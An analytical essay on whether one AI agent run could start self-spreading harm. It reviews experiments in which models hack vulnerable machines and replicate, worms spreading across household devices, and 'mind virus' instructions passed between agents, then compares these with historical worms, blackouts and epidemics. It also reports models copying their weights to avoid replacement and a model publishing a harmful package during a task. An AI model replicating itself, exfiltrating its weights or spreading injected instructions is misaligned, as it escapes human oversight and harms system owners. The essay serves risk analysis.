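Some models refused to take part in many runs. The researchers excluded these refusals from their success rates, which makes sense for measuring ability, but counting them as failures gives a better idea of how often the models did the task when told to.

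| Model | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

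The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, measured by release dates. Each figure comes from 36 runs, which gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In these tests, only the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own *weights*, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

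R is the average number of targets each copy attacks, multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds. Raising the success rate from 6% to 81% reduces the number of targets a copy must attack for R to exceed 1 from 17 to two.

The researchers also let one chain of copies run without human help. They gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was still working and could have attacked another target.

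This chain shows that copies can make further copies, but it is probably not typical. If each step had a 33% chance of success, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Success may have fallen because the later targets were harder, since each step had a different target and the copies mostly kept their abilities.

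Each target server had one simple flaw and no further defenses, so agents that succeeded 81% of the time in this test might succeed much less often against a well-run company. The agents were also explicitly told to copy a model. Air and colleagues measured the ability to self-replicate, which they distinguish from the tendency to try. On that tendency, they cite earlier research in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of computers. In another study, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced.

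Air and colleagues expect open-weight models' success rates to keep rising, and they treat the results for Claude and GPT as an estimate of what open-weight models will eventually reach. Qwen3.5-35B never completed the task, but its successor of the same size succeeded in 13% of runs, which supports the expectation of a rise. However, three releases per company are too few to predict when open-weight models will reach 81%. OpenAI's models, for example, scored zero twice before reaching 33%.

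### Copies on household devices

The Palisade and Guan experiments both used GPUs made for serious computing. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether an AI program could spread across cheap household devices instead. They concluded on 12 October that small models may be only months away from doing this. They expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days, and they think such a program would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

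They based this on three main tests. In the first, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. This ability matters because household devices vary so much that a fixed program might fail on many of them.

The second test checked whether such devices have enough computing power. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model among them because no single box had enough memory for it. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, an attack that needed 50,000 tokens of planning would take about a day and a half, which is consistent with a doubling time of days.

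In the third test, an AI worm tried to spread through eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the test that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Smaller models could complete individual steps but not combine them.

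The third test was simplified in two ways. The simulated devices had an entrance that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the success rate an upper bound. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model on each one instead of copying itself.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system project, made several of these points in a post quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). He added that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, which had instructions to spread. He said the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a reporter for The Register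 raised similar objections, while the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across real household devices. Zhou and Freeman agree, writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The objection about instructions is weaker as a criticism of the forecast, since a criminal could give the same instructions. It matters more to whether an agent with an ordinary task would start spreading a model, which this experiment did not test. Missing logins are also a smaller problem for the forecast than they seem, because in the other two experiments AI models broke into machines before copying a model to them, although those machines were deliberately vulnerable too.

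Small models could leave notes to help later copies set up a model, a result that deserves more attention than the critics gave it. According to Nolan, the first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and the best of the later generations reached 84%. If each copy gained access to two devices and tried to set up a model on both, R would start at 0.9 and rise to about 1.7. Most such chains would die out early, but a chain that survived long enough could begin to grow, so R measured in the first generation would understate the danger. Copies of Slammer could not improve in this way, and the myxomatosis virus needed years of natural selection to improve.

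If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 in their simplified tests by the end of 2026, with working replicators possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate. In the article *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (31 October 2026), Bonifacic argues that the threat is less new than it seems. Attackers have targeted household devices before. At its peak, the Kimwolf botnet controlled more than 2 million devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes and routers.

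An AI version as large as Kimwolf, with 2 million devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model at once, at 15 devices per copy. The researchers estimate that these copies' combined output would match that of only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips, 华尔街见闻 reports. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, it would grow from one to 2 million in about two months. That is long enough for a coordinated response, but Conficker's long decline suggests that many owners would never clean their devices, and people are even less likely to check a TV box than a computer.

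### Instructions that pass between agents

An AI program that copies itself to a new machine has to break in and find enough computing power. A message to an AI agent that is already running can spread without doing either if the agent acts on it and passes it on.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for ideas or goals that spread in this way. The researchers had an AI model repeatedly vary messages, kept those that spread best, and then tested them in two settings.

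In the first experiment, six agents worked together on a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief and a desire to spread it. Some of the beliefs tested were mostly harmless, such as a deep concern for whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans. An agent counted as infected if, at the end, its own notes clearly argued for the belief.

The whale message spread to several agents, which stopped their assigned work and started planning software to translate the clicks of sperm whales. The message about AI dominance spread among agents using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or a Qwen model, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that picked up this message often discussed converting or "purging" the others. Agents rarely did anything truly harmful. When the first agent could contact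 only one other, which then had to pass the message on, the message usually failed to reach the rest.

The second setting tested longer chains. Two agents briefly exchanged messages, and then the researchers wiped their conversation history, so a message could survive only if an agent had saved it in a file. The agent then met a new one, and the process repeated for up to ten steps. Some messages asked for a specific action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency, deleting a user's files or running an unknown program.

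The first carrier passed these messages on in 61% of meetings. Among later carriers, 88% had saved the message in the file that defines their permanent instructions, and they passed it on in 55% of meetings. The other 12% had saved it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they never brought it up. Overall, later carriers averaged about 50%, so R would exceed 1 if each infected agent met more than two new ones. The success rate stayed fairly constant from one step to the next.

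These rates are for messages that the researchers selected because they spread well, and for models that were susceptible to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When it found such a message in its own instructions, it deleted the message and warned the other agent. More capable models were often harder to infect, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers failed to create a message that would make Haiku 4.5 steal secrets and pass the message on, though they had some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

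A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost totally immune to them. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop new messages to overcome it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the message, so the protection could spread too. Adding the warning takes much less work than patching millions of computers, although someone still has to add it to each agent's instructions. Agents with a task were harder to infect than idle ones, mainly because infected agents focused on the task instead of spreading the message.

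The content of a message could change as it spread. One message began as an argument for American dominance and, after several steps, became a statement that the agents depended on a common type of computer hardware and operating system. Another lost its position on AI rights and kept only a promise that agents would treat one another as real. In these chains, the messages spread just as well after the original goal had disappeared. An agent that started such a chain might therefore cause lasting effects that had little to do with its goal.

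Mind viruses spread much less easily through a social network. The researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that connected tens of thousands of them at its peak. Even when a post infected the first agent, that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect any others. Unrelated posts distracted the agents, who also trusted posts less than direct messages. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to start mind viruses but no evidence that any had been very successful.

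Ordinary malware can make up for this weakness. In the imitation network, a message spread moderately well among Gemini 3 Flash agents when it persuaded them to run a program that then rewrote their instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite related work by Zhang and colleagues, in which running contaminated installation instructions immediately infects an agent's files. Such a hybrid has to persuade the agent only once, and fixed code then carries out the remaining steps on that machine.

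### Do the copies count as further action by the AI?

When an AI program copies itself, the switch-off test could mean stopping only the original agent, or stopping every copy and any other agent that is spreading the program's message.

| What spreads | If only the original stops | If all the AI agents involved stop |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed worm that an agent released | Continues | Continues |
| The worm built by Guan and colleagues | Continues | Stops |
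| The chain of copies tested by Air and colleagues | Continues | Stops |
| The device worm tested by Zhou and Freeman | Probably stops | Stops |
| Messages between agents | Continues | Stops until someone restarts an infected agent |

The first reading shows whether one run was enough to start the harm. If the agent on the Canadian machine had gone offline after making its first copy, the chain could still have reached India. The device worm is different because GLM-5.2 directed the copying from one server.

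Under the second reading, the question is whether the harm needs further purposeful action by AI. For an adaptive worm, it does. Each copy has a goal, examines a machine, chooses an attack and tries something else if that fails. Without this reasoning, the worm would stop spreading. Even a partial shutdown could greatly limit the spread. In Guan and colleagues' design, switching off the GPU machines would leave the weaker machines with nothing to plan their attacks.

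When copies choose their own targets or methods, their actions should count as further actions by the AI that started the process. One could object that the copies are separate agents, and they are separate runs that the original may have no way to control. But they have the same kind of goal as the original and often the same weights, and the harm occurs because they keep pursuing that goal. If each copy counted as a new AI, almost any long campaign would look like the result of a single run, provided the AI kept handing the work to a fresh copy of itself.

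Agents that pass on a message are also part of the spread, even though they belong to other people and may never have had the original agent's goal. They read the message, decide whether to accept it and choose how to present it to the next agent. Stopping them all would end the spread temporarily, but the message would still be in their files. An owner who restarted one without cleaning those files could start the spread again.

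If a program that carries a language model would spread just as well with a fixed list of steps in place of the model's choices, the model's reasoning adds little and the program is closer to an ordinary worm. On Guan and colleagues' network, a program following a fixed list would probably have stopped spreading early, because machines with different weaknesses needed different attacks. On eight nearly identical simulated devices with no login, an ordinary script might have done as well as GLM-5.2.

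An AI agent could also combine the two types by using its own judgment to find a widespread weakness and then releasing a fixed worm that exploits it. Switching off every copy of the AI would not stop that worm.

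## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The worms, blackouts, epidemics and market crash differed greatly in speed and in how much of the damage people could undo. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a control case, because it disabled millions of computers without spreading from one to another. In the table, a case passes the switch-off test if most of the harm needed no further action from whoever started it.

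| Case | Mechanism | Seeding act | Time to peak | What limited the spread | What ended it | Reversibility | Switch-off test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Copying | One program | Overnight | Infected only two computer families | Repairs by programmers | Full; no data lost | Passes |
| Slammer, 2003 | Copying | One 376-byte program | Ten minutes at most | Congestion | Few vulnerable machines left | Easy to remove | Passes |
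| Conficker, 2008 | Copying | One program, later updated | About two years | Patched machines | Slow cleanup and replacement | Possible, but took years | Mostly passes |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Copying | One program | Seven hours | Patched machines | Kill switch | Needed backups | Passes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Central push, then copying | Tampered software updates | Minutes to hours in a company | Edges of company networks | Disconnection and rebuilding | Needed backups | Passes |
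| Flash crash, 2010 | Feedback loop | One $4.1 billion sale | 13 minutes | Returning buyers | Probably a trading pause | Nearly full for prices | Unclear |
| Blackout, 2003 | Cascade | One line touching a tree | 68 minutes | Distance and strong local grids | Relays split the grid | Power back in days; deaths permanent | Fails |
| Blackout, 2025 | Cascade | 500-megawatt drop in output | Under 90 seconds | Edge of the Iberian grid | Links to France disconnected | Power back within a day; deaths permanent | Passes |
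| Myxomatosis, 1952 | Copying | Two infected rabbits | Several seasons | Fewer rabbits, later resistance | Still circulating | None | Passes in France |
| Influenza, 1977 | Copying | Unknown, perhaps thousands of people | Months after detection | Older people's immunity | Growing immunity | None for deaths | Probably passes |
| SARS, 2004 | Copying | One infected student | Under four weeks | Close contact needed | Quarantine | None for deaths | Passes |
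| PyPI package, 2026 | Downloads; no spread | One package | Under an hour | Few installations | Registry removed it | Mostly reversible | Partly passes |
| AI-planned worm, 2026 (test) | Copying by AI | One copy | Within seven days | 33 machines | End of trial | Test machines only | Depends on whether copies count |
| Messages between agents, 2026 (test) | Copying by AI | One message | Up to ten steps | Distraction, warnings | End of test | Delete saved messages | Depends on whether other agents count |
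| CrowdStrike, 2024 (control) | Central push; no spread | One faulty update | 78 minutes at most | One company's customers | Company withdrew it | Nearly full, mostly by hand | Passes |

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows and loads early whenever the computer starts, so that it can catch malware that also loads early. An error in that part can crash the whole computer. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that a faulty update on 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many of the affected computers belonged to organizations that run critical services.

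The update described new attack techniques for Falcon to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. Updates of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed at first because earlier updates accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never read it. One part of the July update required a particular value there. The program that checked updates before release was written as if Falcon supplied all 21, so it approved the update. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the missing item and Windows crashed.

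CrowdStrike had run a stress test in March and then released four sets of instructions of the same type without trouble. These successes were weak evidence that the next release would be safe, because none had used the faulty part. The early failures of myxoma virus to spread in Australia were similarly misleading.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were offline for those 78 minutes were unaffected. If the crashes were spread evenly over that time, about 109,000 computers crashed each minute, more than the 75,000 that researchers counted as infected by Slammer in total. But no crashed computer passed the fault to another, so R was zero.

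Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes but did not repair the machines that had already crashed, many of which could not restart properly. Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock (Microsoft, 2024). Delta Air Lines' chief executive said in an interview that the airline had to reset 40,000 servers by hand (OPB, *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million*, 2024). Delta canceled about 7,000 flights. In a regulatory filing reported by Fortune (2024), it expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews. Healthcare Brew reports that 45,000 computers crashed at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, and staff switched to paper records. Healthcare Brew also cites a 2025 study that found network disruptions at 759 hospitals.

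Delta estimated its losses at about $500 million, half of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The outage would have reached the threshold if the other 8.46 million or so computers had cost their owners an average of $60 each. If lost business counts as damage, the total almost certainly reached $1 billion.

Most of the data on the crashed computers survived, which made recovery much easier than after NotPetya. By 29 July, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike was seeing about 99% as many Windows machines online as before it, and the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Maersk also took ten days to recover from NotPetya, but it was restoring only one company's computers. It had to reinstall 2,500 applications as well as its servers and PCs, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*.

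CrowdStrike could have limited the outage by releasing the update in stages. It already did this with new versions of Falcon itself, which went first to its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Smaller, more frequent updates like this one had no such stages until after the outage. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down.

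An AI agent with permission to publish updates could therefore cause wide harm without creating anything that spreads by itself. Under the switch-off test, stopping the agent right after publication would not help, because the distribution system would keep delivering the file, but somebody else could withdraw the file, as the Python registry did with Mythos 5's package. NotPetya also began with a central release, through the tax program's update server. Shutting down that server would have kept the worm from reaching more companies through updates, but it would not have stopped copies already moving through company networks.

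### Small beginnings

Most of the seeding acts were tiny compared with their results. The Slammer program was 376 bytes long, according to Moore and colleagues, shorter than many paragraphs. Two infected rabbits started an epidemic in France that killed most of the country's wild rabbits. The generating unit that shut down early in the afternoon of the 2003 blackout produced about a hundredth of the power that customers later lost.

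The flash crash fits this pattern less well, because a sale of $4.1 billion is large, even though it was a small share of that day's trading. The 1977 influenza epidemic may not fit either, if researchers gave the virus to thousands of military recruits.

The larger problem is that people study these events because they grew. The cases show that a small act can have enormous effects, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Power lines often trip without causing a blackout, and most badly written programs harm nobody outside the organization that runs them. Most of the laboratory SARS infections after the 2003 epidemic led to no others, and Knight Capital's trading error did not spread to other firms.

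Existing conditions usually predicted the outcome better than the size of the act that started the harm. Buyers were already scarce before the flash crash, Spain's grid was poorly prepared for a rise in voltage, and most people in 1977 were too young to be immune to the old influenza virus. An agent about to send a file or place an order would often be unable to observe such conditions, and its supervisors might not know about them either.

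### Speed and lasting damage

Some of the fastest processes did little lasting damage. Administrators could remove Slammer by restarting the server and then patching it or closing the network port the worm used, according to IT World Canada. Share prices recovered within a day of the flash crash, as did Spain's grid after the 2025 blackout. Myxomatosis spread far more slowly, but the rabbit deaths it caused were irreversible.

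NotPetya was both fast and destructive, and Conficker was neither. Speed mainly affects whether people can intervene in time, while lasting damage depends on what happens to each victim.

Slammer's speed also made it easy to notice, because the worm flooded networks with traffic. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm might have gone dormant after infecting every vulnerable machine. Defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify such an attack, and might never have found some of the infected computers. They would have had more time to respond before any later damage, but they would have had no obvious reason to look for the worm.

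### Luck and timing

WannaCry struck on a Friday. Family doctors' practices in England mostly close at weekends, so the attack disrupted them less than it might have, according to the National Audit Office. Health service staff also had two days to prepare for a possible new wave of infections on Monday morning. The CrowdStrike update also went out on a Friday, but the timing was bad for Delta, whose chief executive called that weekend the busiest travel weekend of the summer.

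Maersk's recovery depended on a server that survived because a power cut had taken its office offline before NotPetya arrived. The usual account, given by Bekker (2018), puts the server in Ghana, but Maersk's head of security, Andy Powell, later said it was in Lagos, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

Other apparent strokes of luck owed something to preparation. Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry unknowingly, but through his routine work. Luck played a much smaller part in ending the 2003 blackout, because the relays that split the grid were installed to disconnect lines under abnormal conditions.

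### What the people responsible intended

Intent was a poor guide to the scale of harm. Morris meant his worm to go unnoticed, and the mutual fund company in the flash crash wanted to protect its investments. In *To Our Customers and Partners*, CrowdStrike attributed the outage to a defect and said, "This was not a cyberattack." Yet the outage probably did more economic damage than many deliberate attacks. WannaCry's makers intended to harm their victims, but the ransoms they collected were tiny compared with the damage.

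The makers' intent affected how each worm treated its victims' machines, but it was a much weaker guide to how far the worm would spread. NotPetya's makers left victims no way to recover their files, and most of the infections were in Ukraine, their main target. Conficker's operators, by contrast, profited from keeping infected computers working.

Claude Mythos 5 published its harmful package while trying to solve an assigned exercise. If the package had been able to copy itself, the model's narrow aim would not have limited how far the package spread.

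### How spreading processes end

Many processes slow down when they run out of victims. Slammer and Conficker infected most of the machines available to them, and influenza leaves behind people who are immune. This is a poor safeguard, because most of the harm has already happened by the time it takes effect. New victims can also appear, as they did for myxomatosis and WannaCry.

Automatic stops can act before that happens, but they help only if they suit the failure. Cutting demand suited the overloaded lines in Ohio but not the high voltage in Spain. In the flash crash, the market-wide pause probably helped, while separate pauses at individual trading firms made the fall worse.

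Stopping the spread can also do harm. Moore and colleagues warn that if Slammer had exploited a common service such as the web, blocking its traffic could have caused more disruption than the worm itself.

Central control offers a quick way to stop a process, though opponents may try to get around it. CrowdStrike had to withdraw only one update to stop its distribution. Asghari and colleagues report that after the Conficker Working Group began blocking the worm's 250 daily addresses, the operators released a version that used 50,000. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines. The group later said its biggest shortcoming was failing to clean up infected computers.

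When there is no central way to stop the spread, people have to repair or isolate the victims one by one. Quarantine ended the 2004 SARS outbreak while the chain of infection was still short. The response to the Morris worm was less organized. GAO (1989) found that users did not know where to report it, and one national laboratory received conflicting advice and had no expert on site to judge which repair was reliable. A large computer maker said it had to prepare about 12 versions of each repair for its different systems. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly not supplied repairs for the two main flaws.

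Many of these problems remained 29 years later. The British health department had a plan for cyberattacks when WannaCry struck but had never tested it locally, according to the National Audit Office. Without clear guidance, some health organizations reported the attack to their local police.

### Conditions for severe and lasting harm

To do severe and lasting harm, a spreading process would have to meet five conditions together:

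1. It continues without its originator. All the worms released in the real world did this, and so did the three diseases. The PyPI package and the CrowdStrike update did not spread at all, and the AI-planned worm depended on the AI in its copies.
2. It can reach a very large susceptible pool. WannaCry, Conficker and the diseases could do so. The Morris worm and Slammer could infect relatively few machines, and NotPetya mostly stayed within Ukraine and the networks of companies with offices there.
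3. People cannot contain it in time. Slammer and the 2025 blackout were too fast. The 1977 influenza probably spread unnoticed for months, and nobody could quarantine wild rabbits. Health officials did contain SARS in 2004.
4. No single action can stop most of the harm. WannaCry had a kill switch, the exchange could pause trading in the flash crash, and operators in Ohio could have cut demand. NotPetya and the diseases had no equivalent.
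5. The damage to each victim is serious and hard to undo. WannaCry and NotPetya made files unusable, and SARS and myxomatosis often killed. Slammer and the Morris worm left data intact. The 1977 influenza caused some deaths, but most people recovered.

Only myxomatosis, a disease of rabbits, met all five conditions. Four other cases each missed one: NotPetya had too few potential targets, quarantine contained SARS, a kill switch stopped WannaCry, and the 1977 influenza was usually mild. No single safeguard explains why these four did less harm than they could have.

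Some of the conditions conflict. A worm that quickly disables a computer can no longer spread from it, and a disease that kills its host very fast has less time to infect the next one. Serious damage also attracts attention, which can bring a faster response. But a process can still meet all five conditions. The original myxoma virus killed quickly, but insects still had time to carry it to other rabbits.

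## Whether one run could set off a catastrophe

Myxomatosis met all five conditions for severe and lasting harm after one man infected two rabbits, so a single act can cause such harm. If an AI agent started something similar among people, or in systems they depend on, nearly all of the harm could happen after the agent was switched off. It is much harder to judge how likely this is, and the answer differs between the three thresholds: $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, $100 billion in damage, and $10 trillion in damage or 10 million deaths.

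### One take-off is enough

People usually make technology safer by learning from small failures. This works poorly against a process that only has to take off once, because early outbreaks that could have served as warnings may die out by chance and seem harmless. An agent can also start the spread in many places at once, so it rarely dies out by chance. The spread may then finish before anyone responds, as the Slammer worm's did.

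Past losses are a poor guide to how bad the next event could be. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) examined 2,500 years of data on epidemics and found that deaths were extremely heavy-tailed. It warns against comparing diseases with car accidents or falls from ladders, since one fall does not cause others. Cyber losses have a similar pattern. In many heavy-tailed distributions, the chance that a loss exceeds some large amount x is roughly proportional to

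1/x^α.

Losses above $100 billion are a hundred times rarer than losses above $10 billion if α is 2, but only ten times rarer if α is 1. When α is 1 or below, the theoretical average loss is infinite, so in practice one new event can be large enough to greatly change any average of the earlier ones. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found values of α below 1 across business sectors for losses between 2008 and 2020.

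The evidence on epidemics is less certain. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the data and found that distributions without such a heavy tail fit them equally well. The historical record is therefore not enough to determine how much rarer an epidemic ten times worse would be.

A take-off by itself is also far from a catastrophe. Conficker infected millions of computers, yet nobody has estimated its damage at anywhere near $100 billion.

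### People's reactions and the "flash war"

An agent might not need to create anything that spreads if people or their machines spread the harm for it. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls one version of this a "flash war". For example, two hostile militaries could have automated systems that respond to attacks within seconds. If one system mistakes a movement for an attack and fires, the other could fire back, and the fighting could escalate before commanders understand how it started.

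The name comes from stock market flash crashes, but markets have circuit breakers. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) points out that battlefields have nothing similar. Enemies do not fight through a shared exchange that could halt both sides. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre added that competition makes this worse, since each side has to speed up its decisions if the other does. He expects large-scale machine warfare to be several decades away. So far, militaries have mainly automated narrow tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles. Even in that role, he says, American Patriot systems accidentally hit friendly forces in 2003.

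Scharre's example of what a person can contribute is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought the attack was about as likely to be real as not. But he distrusted the new system, it made little sense for the United States to attack with only five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have considered this context. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that today's language models can reason about such context and that developers could train them to be cautious. This is a fair objection to treating every automated system as a fixed set of rules.

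An agent's run could seed a war with a false alarm or a mistaken order. The switch-off test fits this case awkwardly, because the agent could be off for the whole war, but the harm would still depend on later decisions by people or other automated systems. Even so, nobody may be directing that harm. Each side in an escalating war may believe it is only responding, which makes the war more like a feedback loop. Each response is also a chance to stop, as long as somebody like Petrov is still making the decisions.

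A nuclear war could easily pass the highest threshold, but the flash crash is weak evidence that one could start this way. Traders had already let their programs act without asking for approval, and no nuclear power is known to let programs launch its weapons on those terms.

### Defenders who adapt

An undirected process can't adjust when people work out how to stop it. The Conficker worm could not change itself, so its operators had to release a new version when defenders blocked its addresses. Defenders also learn from one another, so a countermeasure that takes a week to find may spread within a day.

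This advantage takes time to work. It was no help against Slammer or in the last half-minute before the Iberian blackout. It also requires a countermeasure that people can apply, and France never found one for wild rabbits. Diseases can also adapt without anyone directing them, as myxomatosis did.

AI-planned worms can respond to defenders, but only because the AI in their copies keeps acting, so they do not show that one run is enough to cause a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe after all AI involvement has ended, a computer worm must either do most of its damage before defenders catch up or rely on owners who never apply the remedy.

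### Johansmeyer's argument that cyber losses stay limited

Even if a worm spreads widely, its victims can usually repair their systems. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, treats this as the main reason cyberattacks have modest costs. He compares a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which affected 230,000 people for up to six hours, with Hurricane Ida, which left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week. Crews had to reach and replace more than 22,000 power poles and 5,000 transformers that the hurricane had destroyed. He counted 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, which cost about $310 billion in total. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion over nearly the same period.

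*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) extended the list to 24 events, with an average loss of $14.8 billion in 2025 dollars. The email worm SoBig caused the largest loss, $73 billion, in 2003. No event since 2009 has reached the average. In his article on NotPetya, Johansmeyer concludes that "runaway code" may be less of a threat than some people believe. In *Small and Unthreatening* (2026), he argues that militaries should use cyberattacks more, because the fallout from past ones was limited and reversible.

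Johansmeyer acknowledges that the data are poor. Many of his figures come from popular articles that give no method, and estimates for the MyDoom worm range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion before adjusting for inflation. Several of the largest figures depend on a firm that critics accused of exaggerating. If it did exaggerate, the true losses were smaller, which would support his conclusion.

His figures are nevertheless heavy-tailed. The average loss is about three times the median, and SoBig and MyDoom together account for 41% of the total. Ten events cost more than $10 billion. A power law fitted to those ten gives an α of about 1, though this estimate is very rough because there are so few events. At that value, one in ten events above $10 billion would also exceed $100 billion, and there would be about a 35% chance that none of the first ten did. The lack of a $100 billion event so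 far is therefore weak evidence that one can't happen. But only one of the ten events came after 2008, and at that rate the average wait for a $100 billion event would be well over a century.

The disagreement matters most for the middle threshold. By Johansmeyer's own count, 22 of the 24 events cost at least $1 billion, the lowest threshold. The highest threshold, $10 trillion, is 28 times the combined cost of all 24 events. It is also almost three times the size of a $3.5 trillion scenario from Lloyd's of London that he finds hard to believe.

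Whether one run could reach the middle threshold depends a lot on whether the damage stays reversible. Johansmeyer calls reversibility a "natural constraint", but how much it limits the harm depends on what a worm does to each machine. NotPetya's victims had to rebuild their machines, and a worm that damaged power equipment would leave crews with the same kind of repairs as a hurricane does. Eling warns in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* that disruptions could set off a chain reaction across the economy. The study of customers of NotPetya's victims found no sign of losses spreading that far, though NotPetya struck when credit was easy to get. Johansmeyer accepts that a far worse event is possible.

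### RAND's requirements for extinction

In a 2025 report, the research organization RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, a much more extreme outcome. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

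The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without human support. It would need the last ability because some people would survive the initial attack. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would be hard to reach. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

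This is a good argument against extinction from a single run, since an agent that has stopped can't pursue the survivors. It doesn't rule out a single run reaching any of the three thresholds. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800, and the RAND team set aside global catastrophes that fell short of extinction. A process with no objective could kill that many people, as influenza did in 1918.

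A published reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI that had taken control of humanity could kill everyone at any time, even with simple technology. That may be right, but the argument is about an AI that keeps acting, so it doesn't support the idea that one run would be enough.

The usual requirements for losing control of AI also assume that the AI keeps acting. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems can't cause a loss of control and would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown to do so. An agent that starts a spreading process and then stops doesn't need to resist shutdown, but it would still have to evade any oversight during the run.

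### Expected take-offs per year

The number of AI runs is so large that even a tiny chance of a seeding act could matter. The expected number of take-offs is

runs per year × chance that a run seeds a process × chance that the process takes off.

The following table uses invented numbers and assumes 10 billion runs a year.

| Chance that a run seeds a process | Chance of take-off | Expected take-offs per year | Average wait |
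|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 10% | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30% | 0.3 | About 3 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 50% | 50 | About a week |

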